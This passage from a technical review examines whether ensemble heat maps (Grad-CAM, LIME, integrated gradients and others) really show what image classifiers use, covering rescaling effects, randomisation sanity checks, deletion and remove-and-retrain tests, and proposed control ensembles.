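Averaging can also widen a map without any rescaling. Suppose there are three regions, each covering 5% of the image, and each member marks a different pair of them. Every region then has a value of 2/3 in the average, so the width is 15%, compared with 10% for each member. Without rescaling, the width in this example cannot exceed 20%. The mean value of an averaged map equals the mean of the members' mean values, here 0.1, and it would be higher than that if more than 20% of the image had values above 0.5. Rescaling removes this limit, so ten members that each mark a different tenth of an image can produce a rescaled average that covers all of it.

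*Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* makes its wide combined map by taking the maximum of two maps from the same network. The network distinguishes the Eastern and Mexican regional variants of the Bewick's wren's song, using pictures of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. One map came from Grad-CAM and the other from DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity for a reference input, here a plain white image.

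Some of the extra area may not have been part of the song. The researchers note that Grad-CAM often highlighted the echo after a Mexican song had ended, while DeepLIFT marked only the song itself. Taking the maximum keeps whatever Grad-CAM highlighted, including the echo. Because the network was the same for every map, the study shows that extra width can come from how researchers draw the map.

### How rescaling can widen or narrow a map

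Researchers who infer outlines of objects from heat maps have studied rescaling closely, because a poor choice makes their outlines wrong. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, compared several formulas on class activation maps, which can contain negative values. The most common formula subtracts the lowest value and then divides by the range:

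$$F'_i=\frac{F_i-\min(F)}{\max(F)-\min(F)}.$$

Suppose a map runs from −0.1 to 0.4 and most of the background has a value of 0. The formula turns the background into 0.2, which is below a threshold of 0.5. If a single cell drops to −0.6, the background becomes 0.6, and almost the whole image is above the threshold and counts as part of the object. Kim and colleagues found that this happens often enough in real photographs to cause trouble. Dividing by the maximum alone avoids the problem, because the background stays at 0.

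An exceptionally high value has the opposite effect. If most of an object has a value of 0.3 and the peak is 0.4, dividing by the maximum puts the object at 0.75. If one cell rises to 4, the rest of the object falls to 0.075 and the highlighted region shrinks to that cell. One of the formulas in the comparison deals with this by dividing by the 90th-percentile value instead of the maximum. Kim and colleagues propose another that cuts off the lowest values. They scored how well boxes drawn around the highlighted regions matched the birds in a set of photographs, and averaged the scores over three network architectures. For ordinary class activation maps, the average score ranged from 60.2 to 64.3 depending on the formula, even with the best threshold for each.

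Grad-CAM removes negative values, so very low cells don't affect its rescaling, but high peaks do. Averaging can therefore also widen a map when all members respond to the same object. Suppose an object fills 20% of the image and each of three members gives it a value of 0.4, except for a small peak of 1 in a different place for each member. With a threshold of 0.5, each member's map shows only its peak. In the average, the peaks fall to (1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6, while the rest of the object stays at 0.4. Rescaling then divides everything by 0.6, which raises the rest of the object to 0.67, so the ensemble's map covers the whole object. To a reader, it would look as if each member had used one small detail and the ensemble had used the entire object, although every member had also given the rest of the object a value of 0.4.

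Members' maps need rescaling before they are averaged, because a map with large values can otherwise dominate the result, but the choice of rescaling formula also affects how much each map contributes. Mahlau and Nolde show both effects with seven explanation methods applied to one network. PolyCAM, which can produce arbitrarily large values, dominated the unscaled average. After they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, broad maps such as those from Grad-CAM and RISE contributed more than the others, because the formula uses only the lowest and highest values, regardless of how many pixels lie near the top. Formulas that use all the pixel values reduced this imbalance. Mahlau and Nolde also tested a combination rule with a setting that controls the size of the highlighted region, so they could make the map wider or narrower without changing the network.

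The same arithmetic applies to maps from several networks. Suppose one member's map peaks at 8 on the left of the image and another's peaks at 0.8 on the right. If researchers average the maps and then rescale the result, the left peak is 1 and the right peak is 0.1. If they rescale each map first, both peaks are 1 and the highlighted area is about twice as large. Rescaling first gives the members equal weight in the combined map, even if one has a much stronger effect on the ensemble's output.

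### What agreement and disagreement do to averaged maps

In practice, some averaged maps have turned out narrower and others wider. Hsu, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic ovarian tumors recognition system based on ensemble convolutional neural network*, averaged maps to remove unwanted regions. They trained networks to tell benign from malignant tumours in ultrasound images and combined three of them, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and Xception, by adding their confidence scores. The ensemble was 92.15% accurate, against 90.51% for the best single network. Doctors who saw the individual networks' Grad-CAM maps questioned the networks' decisions, because the highlighted areas sometimes missed the tumour even when the answer was right. In the paper's example, part of Xception's map lay on the background and on text in the image. After averaging, the highlighting was fainter on the background and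 stronger on the tumour, and the highlighted area was closer to the one the doctors had drawn.

As with the shared and private regions, averaging the maps kept what they had in common and weakened the rest. But it did not change how the ensemble reached its diagnosis, in which Xception's score still counted as much as either of the others. If the text influenced that score, it also influenced the ensemble, and the averaged map made this harder to see. So neither a wider nor a narrower map is good evidence of what an ensemble uses or ignores.

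*A Robust Ensemble of Convolutional Neural Networks for the Detection of Monkeypox* shows both effects in one ensemble. On a picture of a monkeypox lesion, most members highlighted the central pustule, though some marked the wrinkled skin around it, and the combined map lay entirely on the pustule. On healthy skin, the members' maps all differed, and the researchers attribute the "more dispersed" combined map to this disagreement. An area that only one member focuses on is faint in the combined map, but that member's output still goes into the averaged prediction, so the paper's statement that "the ensemble will not take it into account" is true only of the map.

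Mehmood and colleagues measured agreement between their three networks' maps on 3,205 test images. They marked the area where each map exceeded half of its maximum, then divided the area two maps shared by the total area they covered together. The average was 0.71. For two marked areas of equal size, this means that 83% of each lies inside the other, and that together they cover only 17% more area than either one alone. The figure was lowest, at 0.63, for myeloblasts, immature cells that are hard to tell from similar types.

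They also scored how spread out the maps were, from 0 for all the weight on one pixel to 1 for an even spread. The average was 0.44 when the answer was correct and 0.79 when it was wrong. If a more spread-out map meant more evidence, the wrong answers would have rested on more evidence than the correct ones. That is possible, since an unclear cell may show signs of several types, but it is at least as likely that the networks found no distinctive feature to respond to. The images come from only 16 patients, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. The exact scores also deserve some caution because some of the other figures for the maps are inconsistent. For example, the researchers report 110 images with misplaced attention, but the percentages they give for those cases come to about 48 images. The scores also compare images within one ensemble,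 not an ensemble with a single network.

The best evidence on whether averaging widens maps comes from Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues' *Improving Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2022). They trained networks from different random starting weights to recognise features of skin lesions, such as streaks and small cysts. For each of several explanation methods, they averaged the networks' maps, rescaled them and kept the area above a threshold of 0.3. They then measured the overlap between this area and the region dermatologists had outlined (the intersection), and the total area the two covered together (the union).

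Averaging increased the overlap for all four methods in this comparison. It reduced the union for plain gradient maps, LIME (which hides random groups of image segments and fits a simple formula to the results) and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one). It increased the union for Grad-CAM. The dermatologists' outline is fixed, so the union can change only if the map covers more or less of the area outside it. Averaging therefore removed highlighted area outside the outline for three methods and added some for Grad-CAM. Since the overlap also grew, the Grad-CAM map must have become wider overall. Training and averaging were the same in each case, so whether the ensemble's map spread further beyond the lesion depended on the explanation method. Researchers who remark on an ensemble's wider map most often use Grad-CAM.

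Pazzani and colleagues nevertheless read some of their averaged maps as showing that more features had been found. In one example, they averaged LIME maps from eleven networks for an image of a common goldeneye, a duck. The averaged map marked both the round cheek patch and the striped wing, which distinguish the bird from a similar species, and they concluded that averaging "finds more relevant features". Experienced bird watchers also preferred the averaged maps, giving them a median rating of 5.5 out of 7 for emphasising the right areas, compared with 4 for maps from one network. The type of map made no significant difference to how accurately the participants identified the species (91.3% with averaged maps and 90.1% with the others). Neither the ratings nor the accuracy scores measure what the ensemble used.

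LIME itself may account for part of the improvement. It hides segments at random, and in the birdsong study, repeated runs on the same picture with the same network highlighted different regions. Averaging eleven LIME maps from eleven networks therefore smooths out variation between runs as well as variation between networks. Averaging eleven runs on a single network would separate the two effects. If that map also marked both the cheek and the wing, repeating LIME would be enough to explain the second feature, without the ensemble.

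## Tests that randomise the model or its labels

The argument's third premise is that the ensemble's prediction relies on the regions its heat map highlights. For that to be true, the map must at least depend on the model. But some popular heat maps barely change when researchers replace everything a network has learned with random numbers.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heat maps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with the output of an edge detector on three photographs. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no network or training data, yet some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar to its output. It would draw the same outline of a bird whether the network answered "bird" or "lorry". A heat map showing that outline may seem a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", but its plausible appearance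 is no evidence that it explains the network's answer.

### Replacing the learned weights

In one of their two tests, Adebayo and colleagues remove what the network has learned, layer by layer. They draw a heat map for the trained network, replace the weights of the top layer (the one that produces the logits) with random numbers, and draw the map again. Then they randomise the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, this took 17 stages. In another version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others intact, to see which layers the map depends on.

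At each stage, researchers measure how similar the new map is to the original. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels when sorted by value, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The result can depend on whether researchers keep the signs of the values. If four pixels change from 4, −3, 2 and −1 to 4, 3, −2 and −1, the rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values but only 0.2 for the signed ones. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in the two maps, and another measure compares the directions of edges. As a baseline for unrelated maps, Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with random noise, and the average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on every measure.

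Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided Backprop failed because its maps stayed the same on every architecture and dataset. It is a variant of the gradient map that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also failed. In one example, a network trained to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays had a Guided Backprop map virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with entirely random weights.

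Integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness both gave mixed results. A bird remained recognisable in their maps after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Grad-CAM's result also depends on the measure. By structural similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

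### Shuffling the labels

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorise them, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. They then compare its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, the maps could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

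Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backprop maps also changed visibly, but they still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit. In integrated gradients maps, many signs changed but the shape of the digit was still clear. A reader could easily mistake either of these last two kinds of map for an explanation of a network that had learned to read digits.

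### Why outlines survive

Part of the reason is the way convolutional networks work. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of its output $y$ at pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_p}=\sum_{q\in N(p)}a_q\,w_{q-p},$$

where $N(p)$ is the block of nine positions centred on $p$, $w_{q-p}$ is the filter's weight for position $q$ relative to $p$, and $a_q$ is 1 if the filter's result at $q$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In an evenly coloured area, $a$ is the same at all nine positions, so the gradient is the same across the whole area. Near an edge, $a$ can be 1 at some positions and 0 at others, which makes the gradient differ from its surroundings. The edge then shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

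Methods that multiply the gradient by the image carry over the image's structure more directly. Where a pixel is zero, the product is also zero, so a white digit on a black background appears in the map whatever the gradients are. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed this multiplication from integrated gradients and repeated the weight test on Inception. Without the multiplication, the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomisation was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third stage onwards. For a text classifier, the maps from both versions changed as they should. Whether a method passes the test therefore depends on the kind of model and data it is applied to.

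### How the similarity measure affects the result

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a method can do well in these tests by drawing noise. For two windows $A$ and $B$, structural similarity is

$$\frac{2\mu_A\mu_B+C_1}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\mu$ is a window's mean, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance between the windows, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants. If the windows are unrelated, the covariance is about zero. With $C_2=0.0009$ and variances of 0.04, the second factor is then only 0.011. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would seem to respond perfectly to randomisation. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps gradient maps in this test without making them better explanations.

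The formula probably also explains why Grad-CAM maps kept such a high structural similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used windows of 5 by 5 pixels, and a map enlarged from a coarse grid hardly varies within a window that small. If two unrelated windows each have a variance of 0.0001, the second factor is 0.82, so smooth maps can score as similar even when they are unrelated.

Other measures can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied the weight test to SplitLRP by randomising the last three layers of VGG16. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the similarity of edge directions about 0.99, which suggests no change, but structural similarity was between 0.45 and 0.56.

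Cosine similarity, which treats each map as a vector and measures the angle between the two, is especially unreliable for broad, smooth maps. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) tested a small transformer for medical images that produces its own heat maps. After he randomised all its weights, the cosine similarity between the original and new maps was 0.963, out of a maximum of 1. But their rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between their highest-scoring 10% of patches was 0.109, about what chance would produce. This can happen even with three pixels. The maps (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rank the pixels in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. Researchers testing an ensemble's broad map should therefore not rely on cosine similarity alone.

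*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, gives rank correlations for Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. The figures come from 40 images in four apple classes:

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also blocks 14–17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also blocks 10–13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
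| Also blocks 6–9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Grad-CAM maps changed as soon as the randomisation began, while SmoothGrad maps stayed much the same until it reached earlier blocks. *FedXCrop* therefore counts SmoothGrad as partly failing the test. Neither method's correlation fell to zero, even when the whole network was random. Random filters still respond to the contents of an image, so some of the pattern in a heat map does not come from training.

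Rescaling the maps can make a change undetectable in all of these comparisons. *GeoXplain* (2026) randomised a weather-forecasting model from its output back to its input and found that the total strength of its maps fell almost to zero, which rescaled maps would not show.

### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a good method fail these tests. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained network should use it and a random network will respond to it too. Similar maps from the two networks might then both be correct. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both what the network learns and which images researchers use to test the map.

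To control for this, Yona and Greenfeld compare the networks across several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(t\mid x).$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map for image $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, $S(x;M')$ is the map from a random network, and $P(t\mid x)$ is the probability of the task given the image. They then designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the missing half. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some images and trained one network to name the digit and a second to identify the added shape. Both networks were 99% accurate. Guided Backprop marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from a random network's.

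They also joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled each pair by whichever photograph came from a chosen group of five classes. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs was about 77% accurate. In their example, its map marked only the espresso, which determined the label. The maps of a random network and of a network trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs marked both photographs. In the examples shown, the networks that had not learned the task had the wider maps.

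These experiments disprove the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on the model. On the original tasks, though, a trained and a random network still produce nearly the same map. A doctor looking at such a map of an X-ray could not tell whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld argue from their results that if both Guided Backprop and plain gradients can pass the test, it may be too weak to help researchers choose between methods.

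Binder and colleagues object to the order of randomisation. Starting at the top leaves the lower layers unchanged, and if those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, randomising the layers above them can't make the output depend on it. A faithful map should therefore leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, randomised the rest five times, and drew maps with LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), which divides the class score among the inputs to each layer in turn. The outlines of a fish, a flagstick and a golf ball still stood out, while the grass and the surface of a lake stayed blank.

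Strong activity in the lower layers also tends to dominate the layers above. Binder and colleagues consider two groups of inputs to a unit with random weights, where every value in one group is at least $K$ times every value in the other. They use the Cauchy distribution, which describes the ratio of two random normal values, to bound the chance that the weak group contributes more than the strong one. For groups of equal size and $K=10$, the chance is at most about 3% when the strong group's contribution is positive. Grad-CAM takes its positions from channel activity, so a map may keep some of its bright regions after the layers above are randomised. This fits the correlation of 0.39 in *FedXCrop* when only the classifier was random.

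Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the top of that network, the logits remained correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map hardly changed. A map that changed completely would have been less faithful, because the network's answers had not changed much. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods by how much it changes. They also point out that Guided Backprop and LRP do better than gradient maps when researchers hide the highlighted regions and measure the effect on the output.

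### Smoothed and complexity-based tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the weight test. It averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image, before and after randomisation, to reduce the advantage of noisy methods, and it randomised the layers from the bottom up. Gradient maps then scored as much more similar to their originals than under the original test, while Guided Backprop hardly changed. The largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore accounts for some of the original gap, but most of it remains.

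Their other test avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex a map becomes after researchers randomise the whole network:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\ln p_i.$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the random network's map, $p_i$ is the share of pixels whose values fall into bin $i$ of $B$ bins, and $\xi$ is the entropy of those values. If 90% of the original map's pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, its entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map spreads its pixels evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39 and $q$ is about 3.3. A positive $q$ means that the random network's map is more complex than the original, as Hedström and colleagues expect when a method's maps depend on the network.

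This score can't detect a change in width. A map with high values on 10% of its pixels and low values on the other 90% has the same entropy as one with high values on 90%. If randomisation turned the narrow map into the wide one, $q$ would be zero. If the map became completely flat, every pixel would fall into one bin and $q$ would be −1, although the map had lost all its detail.

Hedström and colleagues compared ten explanation methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best. Guided Backprop ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the original result. A random map usually ranked lower than in the older test, as it should, but in some settings it still beat Grad-CAM by a small margin. The team also scored the tests from 0 to 1 on how reliably they respond to small and large disturbances. One of the revised tests came first in all 16 comparisons, though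 in one case by only 0.651 to 0.650. No score was higher than 0.74. The maps from all ten methods changed to some extent when the weights did, so all ten pass if the only requirement is that the map depends on the model.

### What passing and failing mean

If a map stays the same when the network's weights change completely, researchers can't use it to find out what the network learned. This holds even if the map marks the right object, because an edge detector could do that too. An unchanged map is less conclusive if the network's answers have hardly changed, or if the image contains nothing else to highlight.

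Passing a randomisation test shows only that something in the map depends on the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of explanation methods, calls these tests necessary but not sufficient. A method that marked one random pixel for each set of weights would explain nothing, but it would pass because new weights would produce a new pixel.

*An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* shows that a method's result on these tests can be a very poor guide to how well it finds the source of a signal. The researchers simulated EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain, with a known source on the scalp. Grad-CAM++ and two related methods were among the best at finding the source, but their maps changed the least after the researchers randomised the labels. Guided Grad-CAM was among the worst at finding the source, and its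 maps were among those that changed the most.

A map that depends on the network may still reflect something irrelevant that the network learned. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (Valerio and Ticona, 2026) reports a test in which each photograph was reduced to 16 coloured blocks, too coarse to show a blister. A simple classifier still recognised two thirds of the foot-and-mouth cases, apparently from how the pictures were taken. If a network used the same shortcut, its heat maps could pass both randomisation tests and highlight an animal's mouth, even though the blisters played no part in its answer.

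Researchers sometimes conclude more from a passed randomisation test than it shows. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* reports that when three networks were randomised from the top down, the structural similarity of their Grad-CAM maps fell. The paper concludes that the maps give "reliable" insights into how the networks detect pneumonia. It also says that the three networks highlight different regions, and takes this as support for combining them. The test shows that the maps depend on the networks' weights, but not that the networks use the highlighted regions or that a combination of networks would use more of the lung.

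### Controls for the width of an ensemble's map

All these tests compare two maps made by the same method. None shows whether a difference in width between an ensemble's map and a single network's map means anything. To find out, researchers could build ensembles that have no extra evidence to draw on and check whether their maps still widen. No published study appears to have done this, so the following controls are a proposal.

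For each image, researchers would divide the width of the ensemble's map by the average width of its members' maps:

$$R=\frac{W_{\text{ensemble}}}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m W_m}.$$

They would compute $R$ for the real ensemble and for each control, using the same images, thresholds and rescaling. The ratio matters more than the width because a control's members may themselves have unusually wide or narrow maps.

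The simplest control is an ensemble of identical copies of one network. Averaging their outputs gives the same prediction as a single copy, so the ensemble cannot use more evidence. With Grad-CAM, the copies' maps are also identical, so $R$ must be 1. Any other value would mean that the code has an error or that the researchers processed the maps differently. The control is more informative for LIME and RISE, whose maps vary from run to run, because $R$ then measures how much averaging repeated runs widens the map.

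Another control uses networks with random weights. A simple calculation suggests that their averaged map could widen considerably. Suppose each member's map is a grid of 49 cells with independent random values between 0 and 1, and width is the share of cells above half the maximum. A single map then has a width of about 50%. Averaging five maps brings the values closer together, which raises the width to about 80%. With enough members, the average becomes almost flat and the highlighted area covers the whole image. If researchers subtract the lowest value before rescaling, the width stays at about 50% with five members. Real networks' maps are not independent noise, so researchers have to measure the size of the effect.

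Completely random networks may be a poor choice for this control. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform after the researchers randomised the classifier and the last stage of the network. If a single map already covers the whole image, averaging it with others can't make it wider. Researchers could instead randomise only the top layer of each trained member, or choose a threshold at which the single maps cover a moderate area.

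Members trained on shuffled labels would resemble a real ensemble more closely. Researchers would shuffle the labels once, train every member on them from a different random start, and draw maps for new images. The members' weights would be learned and their maps would vary, but they would have learned nothing about how the images relate to the true labels. If $R$ were as high as in the real ensemble, the extra width would not indicate evidence for the right label. A weakness of this control is that the networks may memorise different details of the training images. Their ensemble could then respond to more of a new image than any one member does, even though none of those details helps it to answer correctly.

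Tasks like those Yona and Greenfeld designed could avoid this problem. Researchers could train the members on images of digits with added shapes, where only the shape determines the label. Any member that is 99% accurate must be using the shape, and the digit offers the ensemble no further evidence. If the ensemble's map covered more of the digit than the members' maps did, the extra width could not reflect useful evidence.

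These controls would also show how often a map widens when the ensemble does not use more evidence, which is the figure missing from the odds formula in the discussion of the five premises. Suppose the real ensemble's map is wider than its members' average on 90% of images. If a control's map is wider on 85%, the ratio is 0.90/0.85, or 1.06, and the extra width provides almost no evidence. If it is wider on only 30%, the ratio is 3. The width would then depend on something the members learned about the task, but researchers would still have to change the highlighted regions to find out whether the ensemble's answer relies on them.

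## Tests of whether the highlighted regions affect the output

A heat map is faithful if the regions it highlights are the ones that affect the model's output. To measure this, researchers usually remove pixels in order of their heat-map values and record how the model's confidence changes.

### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, researchers replace the pixels with the highest values on the map with a filler, such as black or grey, and run the model again. They repeat this with more pixels until none of the image is left, then plot the model's confidence against the share of the image removed. The score is the area under the curve, and a lower area is better because removing important pixels should make the confidence fall early. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin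 and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the most popular measures of their kind.

Suppose a heat map divides a photograph of a husky into four equal parts and ranks them face, chest, legs and snow. The model's confidence in "husky" might change as follows:

| Share of image removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence during deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
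| Confidence during insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion area of

$$0.25\left(\frac{0.9}{2}+0.5+0.2+0.1+\frac{0.1}{2}\right)=0.325,$$

and the same calculation gives an insertion area of 0.70. A map that ranked the parts in reverse, with the snow first, would have a deletion area of 0.70 and an insertion area of 0.325, so the original map is much better.

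The deletion and insertion tests use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. A map with values of 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 for the four parts gets the same scores as one with values of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the first map has a width of 25% and the second has a width of 75%. A good score on either test is therefore no evidence that a map has the right width.

Different measures of faithfulness can also disagree. *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2024) used two scores based on the correlation between the share of pixels deleted and the fall in accuracy. The maps of a large network, ResNet-50, did better than those of smaller networks on one score but poorly on the other. *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns,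 2025) ran experiments across methods and measures and concluded that existing evaluations do not compare heat maps fairly or meaningfully, because each evaluation makes its own implicit assumptions.

### Why masked images are a problem

An image of a husky with its face blacked out is unlike any picture the model saw in training, so the model's confidence may fall even if the hidden pixels were unimportant.

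Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and the original network failed because it had not learned to use such images.

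A map's score can also depend on whether researchers delete pixels by turning them black or white. Turning a pixel black changes nothing if it was already black. Integrated gradients with a black reference image also gives black pixels a value of zero, so its maps may do well when deleted pixels are turned black partly because both procedures give dark areas little or no weight.

Wilfling and colleagues tried to make masked images more familiar to their smaller networks by blacking out random rectangles during training. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't help researchers explain a network that has already been trained without it.

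### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose a more general solution called ROAR (remove and retrain). They make a heat map for every training and test image and replace the highest-valued pixels with the average colour, varying the share replaced from 10% to 90% of the image. They train five networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. Since these networks have learned from altered images, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information.

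Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad all did worse than choosing pixels at random. A version of SmoothGrad that squares the values before averaging them did far better. Hooker and colleagues call these averaging methods "ensembles", but each one averages maps from a single network, not the outputs of several.

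ROAR's weakness is that the retrained network is a different model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR's results reflect which features matter in the dataset more than which features matter to any particular model.

Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They take this as a success for ROAR, but the original model may have relied on the uninformative features, because these shared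 a source of noise with the informative ones.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Let $z$ and $\eta$ be independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and suppose a model has to tell whether $z$ is positive from three features:

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=2z+\eta,\qquad x_3=\eta.$$

The model can compute $x_2-x_3=2z$ and always be right. On its own, $x_3$ contains no information about $z$, but the model needs it to cancel the noise $\eta$. If researchers set $x_3$ to zero, the model is left with $2z+\eta$ and its accuracy falls to about 85%. A model retrained without $x_3$ can compute $x_2-x_1=z$ instead and still always be right. ROAR would therefore rate $x_3$ as unimportant because the other inputs can replace it, even though the original model relies on it.

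*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that the opposite mistake is also possible. Its example amounts to an image of two pixels, each on or off at random, where the label depends only on the left one. Suppose a badly trained network uses the right-hand pixel. A faithful map marks that pixel, but a network retrained without it is perfectly accurate because the left pixel remains, so the map scores badly. A map that marks the left pixel, whichever one the network uses, gets the best possible score.

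Song and colleagues also found that smooth maps have an advantage in ROAR. Networks retrained on bird photographs with half the pixels removed were 71% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle. Blurring a heat map makes it mark more compact areas, and this improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring cannot add information about the network, so the better scores did not come from better explanations.

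This advantage probably helps Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than the paper's method in a ROAR test, but the gap disappeared when the researchers smoothed their maps. Averaging the maps of an ensemble's members also tends to smooth them. An averaged map could therefore score better than a single network's map without giving any more information about what the ensemble uses.

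### Planting a feature with a known role

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by adding a feature to the images and controlling its relation to the label, as Yona and Greenfeld did with shapes added to handwritten digits. If accuracy shows that the network uses the feature, a faithful map should mark it. A complete test also needs a feature that the network doesn't use, which the map should leave blank.

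A map can miss a region that affects the output. In one well-known set of photographs, about 20% of the training images of horses had a watermark that networks could use as a shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) cites this case and warns that the explanation for a particular image may not show a shortcut, even when the model uses it consistently.

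*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) demonstrates the opposite failure in Grad-CAM and related methods, which can highlight parts of an image that the network doesn't use at all. The cause is that Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole grid. Suppose the layers above the grid ignore its bottom row, and the only channel and its gradients are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

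The average gradient is 0.2, so the map is

$$0.2\,A=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.2\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map's highest value is in the bottom row, although nothing there can affect the logit. This particular error can't occur in networks that end with global average pooling, but it can in networks such as VGG.

### A study of watermarks and brightness

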